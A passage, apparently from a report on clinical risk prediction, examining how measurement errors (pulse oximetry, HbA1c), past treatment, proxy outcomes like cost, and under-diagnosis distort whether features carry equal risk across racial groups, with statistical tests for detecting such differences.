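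Missing entries alone cannot explain the odds ratios either. Suppose an affected relative multiplies everyone's risk by 1.74, and 8.4% of Black participants have one, the same as the share of White participants who reported one. Since 5.9% of Black participants reported one, about 2.7% of the others would have an affected relative they did not mention. This would lower the odds ratio only from 1.74 to 1.71. To lower it to 1.29, the top of the interval for Black participants, almost half of those who reported no family history would need to have one. False entries have a stronger effect, but about 60% of the reported histories would have to be wrong to lower it that far.

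Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute. They repeated the analysis after adding education, income and insurance to the model, counting "don't know" as a separate answer or as a yes, and changing the definition of the outcome. Family history still predicted cancer better in White participants, and they conclude that under-reporting is an important cause of this difference. The checks show that the difference is robust, but they don't show that under-reporting causes it. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference, since the confidence interval for the interaction runs from 0.37 to 0.87.

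Data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large study of American women past the menopause, show the opposite pattern. Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues (2017), in *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer*, followed 75,999 of its participants. A family history multiplied the rate of colorectal cancer by 1.80 in African American women (interval 1.10 to 2.93) and by 1.31 in White women (1.11 to 1.55). Only 98 African American women developed the cancer, 21 of whom had reported an affected relative, and the researchers thought these numbers too small to test the difference between the groups. The analysis is fair evidence that family history matters in Black women, but poor evidence that it matters more for them than for White women.

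The two studies may disagree because they recorded family history in different populations and in different ways. Among women without cancer in the Women's Health Initiative, 13.9% of Black women and 15.2% of White women reported an affected relative, a much smaller gap than in the southern study. Nearly all the women had health insurance, and Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues excluded those with missing answers instead of counting them as having no family history. Family history may predict cancer equally well in Black patients who have had a good chance to learn their relatives' history. If so, the interaction of 0.56 describes the records of one population and would not transfer to another. A developer who used it in a score for women like those in the Women's Health Initiative would give Black women's family histories too little weight.

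### How a pulse oximeter reads oxygen through skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen, and many hospital scores for spotting patients who are getting worse include it as a feature.

The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries. With each heartbeat, fresh arterial blood enters the finger and the amount of light coming through changes slightly. For each colour, the device divides this change, ΔT, by the average light coming through, T. It then divides the red result by the infrared result:

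R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared).

A low R means a lot of oxygen. The device converts R into a percentage with the formula C₁ − C₂R. The manufacturer finds the two constants by comparing R with oxygen levels measured in blood samples from volunteers.

The skin pigment melanin raises a pulse oximeter's reading even when the patient's oxygen has not changed. Engineers long expected skin colour to cancel out, because melanin absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the error to the light sources in ordinary oximeters, which emit a band of wavelengths typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in that band, so the red light that gets through is shifted towards longer ones, where blood with oxygen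 and blood without it look more alike. This lowers R, which raises the reading.

About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the formula suits light skin best. Recruiting mostly people with dark skin would just shift the error to patients with light skin, whose readings would then be too low.

### The same reading in different patients

In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) compared 87,971 pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from American hospitals, mostly from intensive care. They defined hidden hypoxaemia, dangerously low oxygen that the device misses, as a blood oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 88% or more. The risk of hidden hypoxaemia was 5% at a reading of 94% for White patients, 95% for Asian patients, and 97% for Black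 and Hispanic patients. Among patients with readings of 93% to 96%, 10.9% of Black patients and 6.5% of White patients had hidden hypoxaemia. Treating 94% as safe for everyone therefore exposes Black patients to more risk.

Patients with hidden hypoxaemia died in hospital more often than those without it (20.6% versus 14.7% among Black patients, and 26.1% versus 15.0% among White patients). Wong and colleagues could not tell whether the missed diagnosis harmed these patients or whether the pulse oximeter works less well in people who are already sicker.

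The study's sample also includes only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood test, so the exact percentages it found may not hold for other patients. Doctors ordered the test in 5.6% of White patients' hospital encounters and 2.8% of Black patients' encounters.

Most hospital patients are not in intensive care, so *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, using 30,039 pairs of readings. When the pulse oximeter showed 92% or more, arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% in 15.6% of pairs from White patients and 19.6% of pairs from Black patients. The gap was still four percentage points after adjusting for age, sex and illnesses, and it was similar when the two measurements were at most two minutes apart. Both rates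 are much higher than in intensive care, perhaps because ward doctors seldom take arterial blood unless a patient worries them, but the relative difference between Black and White patients is smaller.

Valbuena and colleagues examined whether doctors can trust later clip readings once a blood test has agreed with the clip. They used days when a patient had two pairs of readings, each pair being a clip reading and a blood test. If the first pair agreed closely and the clip later showed 92%, the chance of hidden hypoxaemia was 2.7% in White patients and 12.9% in Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is very uncertain, with an interval that reaches 29%, but it doesn't support relying on a single blood test.

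Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, reviewed 44 studies, most of which also found that oximeters overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin. Half of the 18 studies that recruited patients and followed a plan set in advance found no such error, but the largest of these included only one person with dark skin. Across all 44 studies, researchers measured the skin tone of 1.1% of participants and relied on recorded ethnicity for the rest. Martin and colleagues consider the clinical importance of the error unclear, though the error is probably larger at lower oxygen levels, when an accurate reading matters most.

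### Why a small error doubles the risk

The average error is small. In the pooled figures that Benner and colleagues used, oximeters read 1.16 percentage points too high in Black patients and 0.44 points too high in White patients. The errors also vary more from reading to reading in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.48 points compared with 3.80. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of hidden hypoxaemia at a given reading is

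1 − Φ((reading − 88 − average error) / standard deviation),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a reading of 94%, this gives 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients.

Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would correct only part of this. If their average error fell to 0.44 points but the spread of errors stayed the same, the chance at a reading of 94% would still be about 11%. The correction would also be wrong for many individuals, because people who describe themselves as Black vary widely in skin tone.

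Benner and colleagues propose instead using a light source with a single wavelength, such as a laser, which has no band of wavelengths for melanin to shift. In their model, this would reduce hidden hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients, from 5.4% to 0.9%, and by 65% in White patients, from 2.6% to 0.9%. White patients would benefit too because their skin also contains melanin. Benner and colleagues forecast these figures by drawing a straight line through the average errors for two groups and extending it to skin with no melanin. They did not test a device on patients. Lasers would also need checks that they do not overheat the skin.

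### What regulators ask of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still uses the pulse oximeter guidance it issued in 2013. According to Wong and colleagues, the FDA asks there that at least 15% of test participants have diverse skin pigmentation, including two with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency published a draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones*, the agency mainly asks for more representative participants and for both subjective and objective measures of their skin tone. A manufacturer that showed comparable accuracy across skin tones could say so on the label.

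The draft guidance is not in force, and even the final version would not bind manufacturers. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that finishing it was only a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

In July 2026, Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that the FDA had cleared a sensor with an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This figure is a root mean square, which combines the average error and the spread into one number. It does not show whether the errors are equal for light and dark skin, and test results may not carry over to hospital patients. The pooled hospital figures above imply errors of about 3.8% for White patients and 4.6% for Black patients.

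### Haemoglobin A1c and the life of a red blood cell

Haemoglobin A1c is the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it. Glucose attaches gradually while a red blood cell is alive, so the share reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Doctors diagnose diabetes when the result is 6.5% or higher.

The A1c result also depends on how long red blood cells live, because a cell that dies young has had less time to collect glucose. A1c is roughly proportional to the average age of the cells. If a patient's cells live 10% shorter than usual, a blood sugar level that would normally give 6.5% gives about 5.9%. Anything below 6.0% is normal under the World Health Organization's thresholds, so the test would miss this patient's diabetes.

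Sickle cell trait can also distort an A1c result. People with the trait have one copy of the gene for sickle haemoglobin, which makes up 30% to 40% of their haemoglobin, and they are usually healthy. Researchers disagree about why the test goes wrong. Kweka, Lyimo and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of hemoglobinopathies and glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency on diagnosis of diabetes*, suggest that red cells may not live as long in people with the trait. Rakotonjafiniarivo, Fenomanana and colleagues (2026), in *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait*, write that the cells usually have a normal lifespan and that sickle haemoglobin interferes with some laboratory methods. They describe a woman with the trait whose A1c was 10.1% by one method and 7.6% by another, though a single case is little evidence of how common the problem is.

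Kweka and colleagues tested 431 adults in north-western Tanzania, 110 of whom had the trait. They compared A1c with a glucose tolerance test, which measures blood sugar two hours after a sweet drink, and counted prediabetes and diabetes together.

| | With sickle cell trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A1c abnormal | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| Glucose test abnormal | 54.5% | 47.0% |
| Share of abnormal glucose tests that A1c also caught | 21.7% | 62.9% |
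| Glucose test abnormal when A1c was abnormal | 13 of 22 (59%) | 95 of 178 (53%) |
| Glucose test abnormal when A1c was normal | 47 of 88 (53%) | 56 of 143 (39%) |

Diabetes appeared far less common in people with the trait than in people without it when measured by A1c, but slightly more common when measured by the glucose test. As in the example with missing entries, a normal A1c was less reassuring for people with the trait. Among people with a normal A1c, 53% of those with the trait had an abnormal glucose test, compared with 39% of those without it.

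The size of the effect is doubtful, however. The test performed badly even in people without the trait, flagging about half of those with normal glucose. Most participants had HIV, and Kweka and colleagues limit their finding to the one portable device they used. The paper also gives a median A1c of 5.6% for people without the trait, which conflicts with its report that more than half of them reached 6.0%.

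### Correcting for race or for the trait

American studies have found that A1c errs in both directions among people whom a medical record would simply call Black. Khosla, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, reviewed twelve of these studies. In African Americans, A1c tended to be too high for the person's blood sugar, which leads to overdiagnosis. In one study of people without diabetes, African Americans' A1c averaged 0.19 percentage points higher than White people's. In African immigrants, the standard cut-offs missed cases, and one small study found the same in Haitian Americans. All four studies of African immigrants came from a single research project near Washington, so they are weaker evidence than four independent studies would be.

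If a laboratory subtracted 0.19 points from every Black patient's result, this would help African Americans on average but make the test miss even more diabetes in African immigrants. Everyone in the Tanzanian study was African, so a correction by race would have changed every result by the same amount, even though the underdiagnosis was concentrated in the quarter of participants with the trait. The race term that doctors once used when estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has drawn similar criticism.

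A correction for the trait itself would reach the people who need it, whatever their race. Rakotonjafiniarivo and colleagues cite estimates that about 18% of people in Africa and 0.2% of people in Europe have the trait, so race is a poor guide to who has it, even where the difference is largest. But the correction would have to differ by laboratory method, since some methods give results that are much too low for people with the trait and others are nearly right.

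It would also leave the higher readings of African Americans unexplained. In one study of 885 patients that Khosla and colleagues reviewed, the trait neither changed the relationship between A1c and blood sugar nor accounted for the difference between Black and White patients. If A1c helps define who has diabetes, as in the American survey of diabetes and BMI by Aggarwal and colleagues, this unexplained error can affect the outcome as well as the features.

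A doctor who doubts a patient's A1c result can measure glucose directly or use a fructosamine test, which measures the sugar attached to proteins in the blood. Sickle haemoglobin does not affect this test.

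## How do past care and the choice of outcome change what a feature predicts?

Errors in the recorded outcome can mislead a developer as much as errors in the features. Patients in the data received medical care, so their outcomes show how dangerous a feature was under the usual treatment for people with it. Developers also often cannot observe the state of health they care about, so they predict a proxy, such as the cost of care or a doctor's diagnosis. If treatment or record-keeping differs between groups, a feature can predict different recorded outcomes in each group even when the disease behaves the same way, and a score fitted to those records can still look perfectly calibrated.

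### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

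The recorded risk of patients with features X is an average over the treatments T that they received:

P(Y=1 | X) = Σₜ P(T=t | X) × P(Y=1 | X, T=t).

The last term depends on the disease and how well each treatment works, but the term before it depends on the hospital's usual practice. Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 25% risk of dying on an ordinary ward and a 5% risk in intensive care. Suppose also that patients without asthma all go to an ordinary ward and have an 11% risk.

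| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients sent to intensive care | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded risk with asthma | 7% | 21% |
| Recorded risk without asthma | 11% | 11% |

Asthma appears to protect patients at hospital A and to nearly double their risk at hospital B, although the disease and the treatments are the same. A score built at hospital A would be calibrated there, but at hospital B it would estimate asthma patients' risk at a third of its real value. The same error could occur within one hospital if its doctors sent asthma patients from one group to intensive care more readily than those from another.

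Hospital A would also harm its own patients if it used the score to decide whom to admit. Doctors would send asthma patients home first because their score is 7%. Testing the score on patients it was not fitted to would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to predict what will happen under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without it.

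The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers rejected it for use on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma error, they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

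Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer type of model, which graphs the effect of each feature, to 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.9% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. They proposed deleting such a term or redrawing its graph. This removes an obvious danger, but someone has to judge what the new value should be. Deleting the asthma term assumes that asthma makes no difference to risk, which the doctors did not believe.

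### When the score changes the care

Once doctors act on a score, it affects the outcomes that researchers later use to evaluate it. At hospital A, a rise in deaths among asthma patients would eventually show that their scores were too low. Paulus and Kent describe a case that would be harder to notice. A model predicts deaths in intensive care, and doctors use it to judge whether further treatment is futile. If its data come from many hospitals, the model may give a higher risk to the kinds of patients who mostly go to hospitals with less aggressive or poorer care. Doctors might then withdraw treatment from these patients sooner, and their deaths would seem to confirm the prediction.

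*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a harmful model of this kind can still separate patients who die from patients who survive, both before and after doctors start using it. It also shows that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, they either have not changed how they treat patients or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference.

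Suppose a score gives certain patients a 60% risk of death, doctors withdraw treatment, and 95% of the patients die. The score is now miscalibrated and appears too low. If a developer refits it to the new records, the refitted score will give these patients a 95% risk and will stay calibrated as long as doctors keep withdrawing treatment.

Past care can also determine who enters the data. The American Heart Association's heart failure score uses race and assigns Black patients a lower risk, because they died in hospital less often in the data used to build it. Patients who had already seen one of a hospital's cardiologists were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one. Coots and colleagues therefore suggest that the Black patients who were admitted to the service may have had unusually good access to care. If so, the score could underestimate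 the risk of Black patients at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured people. Nobody has shown that this explains the lower death rate, but the possibility makes the race term hard to trust in a different hospital.

### Cost as a proxy for need

Outside researchers can seldom examine a commercial score together with its inputs and the later health of its patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did so in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, for a score that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

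The score used insurance claims from one year to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered them for it. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

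| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs differed by less than 5%, so the score was close to calibrated for cost. But at the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 points higher and their haemoglobin A1c 0.6 percentage points higher. A1c tends to read too high in African Americans, but the 0.19-point excess found in one earlier study would explain only about a third of that gap.

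Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical barriers, such as transport and work, and poorer relations between Black patients and their doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the cause, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

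The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation treats every chronic condition as equally serious and assumes that the sickest patients benefit most. The count of conditions also relies on doctors' diagnoses, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so missed diagnoses would probably make the racial gap look smaller than it is.

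To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
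| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also found that high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly on its measure when selected by predicted cost, but not when selected by predicted chronic conditions.

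The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a mixture of health and cost, which reduced by 84% the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database identifies the developer as Optum, which thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". Fierce Healthcare's *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019) reported that two New York state departments had written to the head of UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company.

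The 84% reduction comes from a trial of the new outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include it in a future version of the algorithm, but their paper does not report a release. A later review by Coots and colleagues describes predicting costs as a common strategy. There is good evidence that a better outcome would remove most of this bias, but much less evidence that health systems have adopted one.

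A proxy can also favour one group even when no group faces barriers to care. The Framingham Risk Score, an early heart risk model, predicted only coronary heart disease. According to Coots and colleagues, Black Americans have higher rates of heart failure, so the score left out more of their total cardiovascular risk. The Pooled Cohort Equations also omitted heart failure, but PREVENT now includes it.

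Replacing one outcome with another may create a new problem. Some researchers want to choose people for lung cancer screening based on how many years of life it would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so a model that does this could rank them lower for reasons unrelated to their lungs.

### Diagnosis as a proxy for disease

Whether a patient is diagnosed depends on testing as well as disease. Paulus and Kent note that affluent communities have inflated rates of thyroid and breast cancer because their residents get more tests. A model that predicts diagnoses might therefore direct even more screening to these communities, and the cancers found there would seem to justify it.

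Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured the effect for diabetes, using the national survey behind their screening example. Participants took a blood test and reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. The researchers counted anyone with a positive test or a diagnosis as having diabetes. They then trained a model to predict only the doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, and compared its scores with who had diabetes by either measure.

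As expected, the model underestimated risk in every group, because the fuller outcome includes undiagnosed patients as well as diagnosed ones. But the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who were more likely to have diabetes than White patients with the same score, even though the model took race and ethnicity into account. A model trained with the same inputs on the fuller outcome did not show this difference.

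Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think the gap for Black patients is partly due to unequal access to care, because Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients in similar health. The comparison cannot separate this from other causes. If the blood test was haemoglobin A1c, errors in the test could also explain some of the gap.

### How adding the group can make a score worse

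Adding a patient's group as an input can correct a risk score when outcomes are recorded correctly, but it can make the score worse when doctors miss more cases in one group. If doctors make no false diagnoses, the recorded risk is the real risk multiplied by the share of cases they diagnose.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 10% | 12% |
| Share of cases that doctors diagnose | 90% | 60% |
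| Recorded risk, and group-aware score | 9% | 7.2% |
| Group-blind score | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Group 2 has a higher real risk than group 1 but a lower recorded risk. With a screening threshold of 8%, everyone would get a test under the group-blind score, but only group 1 would under the group-aware score. The group-aware score would still look better in a calibration check against the diagnoses, because it matches them exactly.

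Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove a general version of this. Let Y′ be the proxy outcome, Y the true one, Z the feature that a developer might add, and X the other features. For a feature with two values, such as membership of one of two groups, leaving it out gives better predictions of Y if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

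Among patients who are otherwise alike, the feature is associated with a higher risk of the true outcome but a lower risk of the recorded one, or the reverse. In the example, being in group 2 raises the true risk by 2 percentage points but lowers the recorded risk by 1.8 points.

Features other than race or sex can have the same effect. Two patients may have the same number of illnesses on record, though one sees a doctor every month and the other has gone once in five years. The second patient probably has more undiagnosed illness. But a model trained to predict future diagnoses would give the first patient the higher score, because frequent visits lead to more diagnoses.

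Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic copy of the health-cost data. One model predicted future costs from 150 features, including race, age, sex and past costs. The other used only the 128 features that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. They removed the demographic features and past costs together, so the result does not show that including race alone did any harm.

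Under-recording has to be severe to reverse a large difference in risk. For example, Asian Americans had about 2.7 times the diabetes risk of White Americans at the age of 35 and a body mass index of 25. For their recorded risk to be lower, doctors would have to diagnose Asian patients who have diabetes less than 37% as often as White patients who have it. If under-diagnosis is less severe than that, adding ethnicity moves the scores in the right direction, though the scores for Asian patients remain too low. A reversal is most likely when the real risks are close together and access to care is very unequal.

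### Every check uses the same records

In practice, developers calculate calibration and error rates from the recorded outcome, Y′. A developer who checks a score against the records used to build it will therefore not find a fault in those records, whichever definition of fairness she uses.

Error rates can even look better for the group in which doctors miss more cases. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, including 200 with a certain feature, such as obesity. In both groups, the disease affects 30% of patients with the feature and 5% of the others. Doctors diagnose every case in group 1. In group 2, they test everyone with the feature but find only 10 of the 40 cases among the others. A score flags all patients with the feature.

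| | Group 1 | Group 2, on record | Group 2, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the feature | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Cases without it | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 800 (1.3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| True positive rate | 60% | 86% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 15% | 16% |

In the recorded data, the score seems to catch a much larger share of cases in group 2, although it actually catches the same share in both groups. The feature also appears to multiply risk by 24 in group 2 and by six in group 1. A developer might conclude that the feature needs a different weight in each group, even though its true relationship to risk is the same in both.

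Demographic parity does not depend on the recorded outcome, but it would not have revealed the health-cost score's bias against Black patients either. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic entry, so by that measure the score would have appeared to favour them.

Finding this kind of fault requires information that depends less on the care patients have received. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a survey that tested people for diabetes whether or not a doctor had suspected it. When measuring the true outcome in everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring it in a smaller sample. If that is impossible too, a developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and see whether the choice of features changes.

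The hospitals had recorded the deaths correctly, so better measurement would not have solved the asthma problem. The developers needed to know how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care. A trial that randomly withheld that care would answer this, but no hospital could ethically run one.

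## How can one check whether a feature carries the same risk in every group?

If the recorded outcomes are reliable, a developer can use them to check whether the same features carry the same risk in every group. If they do, knowing the group should not help to predict who falls ill among patients with the same features. Several tests build on this idea, and each can miss some differences.

### Why comparing accuracy between groups does not help

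The usual check is to compare a score's accuracy across groups, but Pfohl and colleagues show that this comparison can't establish whether a feature carries the same risk in every group. Under each kind of shift they examined, the accuracy of the best possible score can differ between groups. This is true even under covariate shift, where the features carry the same risk for everyone, because risks near 50% are the hardest to predict and accuracy therefore depends on each group's mix of patients.

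In one of the two earlier examples, a feature carries the same risk in both groups, but 200 of 1,000 patients have it in group 1 and 500 of 1,000 in group 2. In the other, 200 of 1,000 patients in each group have the feature, but it carries no information in group 2. The table gives the mean squared error of the best group-blind score.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mapping, different mix of features | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
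| Different mapping, same mix of features | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.010 |

The gap is five times larger in the example where the assumption holds.

### Calibration curves by group

A developer can draw a calibration curve for each group by sorting its patients into bands by score and plotting the share in each band who had the outcome. If the curves differ, patients with the same score have different risks in different groups. The relationship between features and risk may differ between the groups, or the score may fit that relationship badly. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship is too high in some places and too low in others, so a group whose members cluster in one of those places will look miscalibrated even if the relationship is the same in every group.

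Checking calibration within each group helps show whether features carry the same risk in every group only if the score is group-blind. A good group-aware score is calibrated in every group whether or not they do. PREVENT has separate equations for women and men, so good calibration in both sexes would not show whether cholesterol carries the same risk in both. Its calibration across racial groups is better evidence, because race is not an input.

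Opposite errors can cancel even when a score is group-blind. Suppose smokers have a 5% risk and people with diabetes a 15% risk in group 1, and these risks are reversed in group 2. If all four sets of patients are equally large, the best group-blind score gives everyone 10%, and both groups' calibration curves pass through 10%.

Summary figures can hide large errors in individual score bands. In the simulated data of *KAISEN*, the average distance between score and outcome was about 7 percentage points, but in the worst band it averaged 34 points. Some of the larger gap is probably due to chance, since many bands held few patients.

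### Interactions and the direct test

A developer can look for features whose risk differs between groups by fitting two regression models, one with interactions between group and features and one without, and testing whether the first fits significantly better. This test could reveal, for example, that family history has a different weight in Black and White patients. But if both models give each group its own baseline, the comparison only tests whether relative risks differ, so it can miss a difference in absolute risk.

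The direct test compares a model that leaves out the patient's group with one that can use it in any way that improves prediction. If the second model predicts better on new patients, the group carries information that the features do not.

The second model needs a term for the group and interactions between the group and the features, or a separate fit for each group. A common shortcut is to add only the group term and check whether its weight differs from zero, but this can miss differences in risk. In the example with the uninformative feature, the group-blind score correctly predicts 100 cases in each group, so the term's weight would be exactly zero even though all four risks are wrong. For example, when Pfohl and colleagues predicted income in the census data, adding race or ethnicity as an input left the "Other" group miscalibrated, but fitting a separate model for each group mostly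 corrected it. They suspect that the combined model fit this group poorly because it was small.

In the simulations, knowing the group improved the log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and the net benefit, which is the value of correct decisions minus the weighted harm of unnecessary ones. Sensitivity and specificity did not show the improvement reliably, because one often rose while the other fell.

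With enough data, the direct test can detect any difference between groups in how features relate to risk, provided the second model is flexible enough to fit it. The test does not identify the cause of the difference, and in a very large dataset it will also detect differences too small to matter to any patient.

### Giving the groups the same mix of features

Pfohl and colleagues propose a test that starts from the gap in accuracy and checks whether the mix of features explains it. They take all patients from every group and weight each one by the probability that someone with those features belongs to group a. The weighted population then has the same mix of features as group a, and the test statistic is

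T = average error in group a − weighted average error in the whole population.

For a group-blind score, T should be zero if the mapping is shared.

In the first example above, 700 of the 2,000 patients have the feature, 200 of them in group 1. Matching group 1's mix gives each patient with the feature a weight of 200/700, or 0.29, and each patient without it a weight of 800/1,300, or 0.62. This lowers the average squared error in the whole population from 0.104 to 0.080, the same as in group 1, so T is zero and the mix explains the whole gap. In the second example, the groups already have the same mix, so the weights change nothing. Group 1's error stays 0.005 below the population average and group 2's stays 0.005 above it, so the mapping must differ between the groups.

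In the simulations, weighting by the features removed the gaps for scores that ignored group membership only under covariate shift or when the features nearly identified the group. In the census data, weighting explained more of the gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. This fits the finding that adding race or ethnicity improved predictions of insurance more than predictions of income.

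The developer does not have to guess which interactions matter, but she does need a good model of who belongs to which group, and the test has several blind spots:

- T is an average, so a risk that is too high for some patients can offset one that is too low for others. In the second example, the errors for patients with and without the feature partly cancel, which is why T is only 0.005.
- If hardly any patients in different groups have the same features, there is nobody to compare. The test then finds no difference, whatever the truth.
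- A group-blind score that fits badly still passes if the mapping is shared. Passing is evidence about the features, and it does not show that the score is any good.
- Selection can create a difference or hide one. If a feature means a 20% risk in both groups but half the cases in group 2 never enter the data, the recorded risk there is 10 in 90, or 11%.

The last problem affects every test in this section, and no amount of data from the same source would fix it.

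### How many cases it takes to see an interaction

Suppose 20% of patients have a feature that doubles the risk of a rare disease in a large group, which has 3,000 cases. A small group has only 60 cases. Because people without the disease are plentiful, the uncertainty of a relative risk depends almost entirely on the number of cases with the feature, a, and without it, b. On a logarithmic scale, its standard error is about

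√(1/a + 1/b).

In the large group, 1,000 cases have the feature and 2,000 do not, so the standard error is 0.04. If the feature makes no difference in the small group, 12 cases have it and 48 do not, which gives a standard error of 0.32. The true difference between the groups is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The estimated difference must be at least 0.64 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will miss the true difference almost half the time.

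| Relative risk in the small group (2.0 in the large group) | Chance of detecting the difference with 60 cases | Cases needed in the small group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 57% | about 105 |
| 1.5 | 17% | about 560 |

If 1% of people develop the disease during the study, observing 560 cases in the small group requires following 56,000 of its members. Recruiting more people from the large group would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small one.

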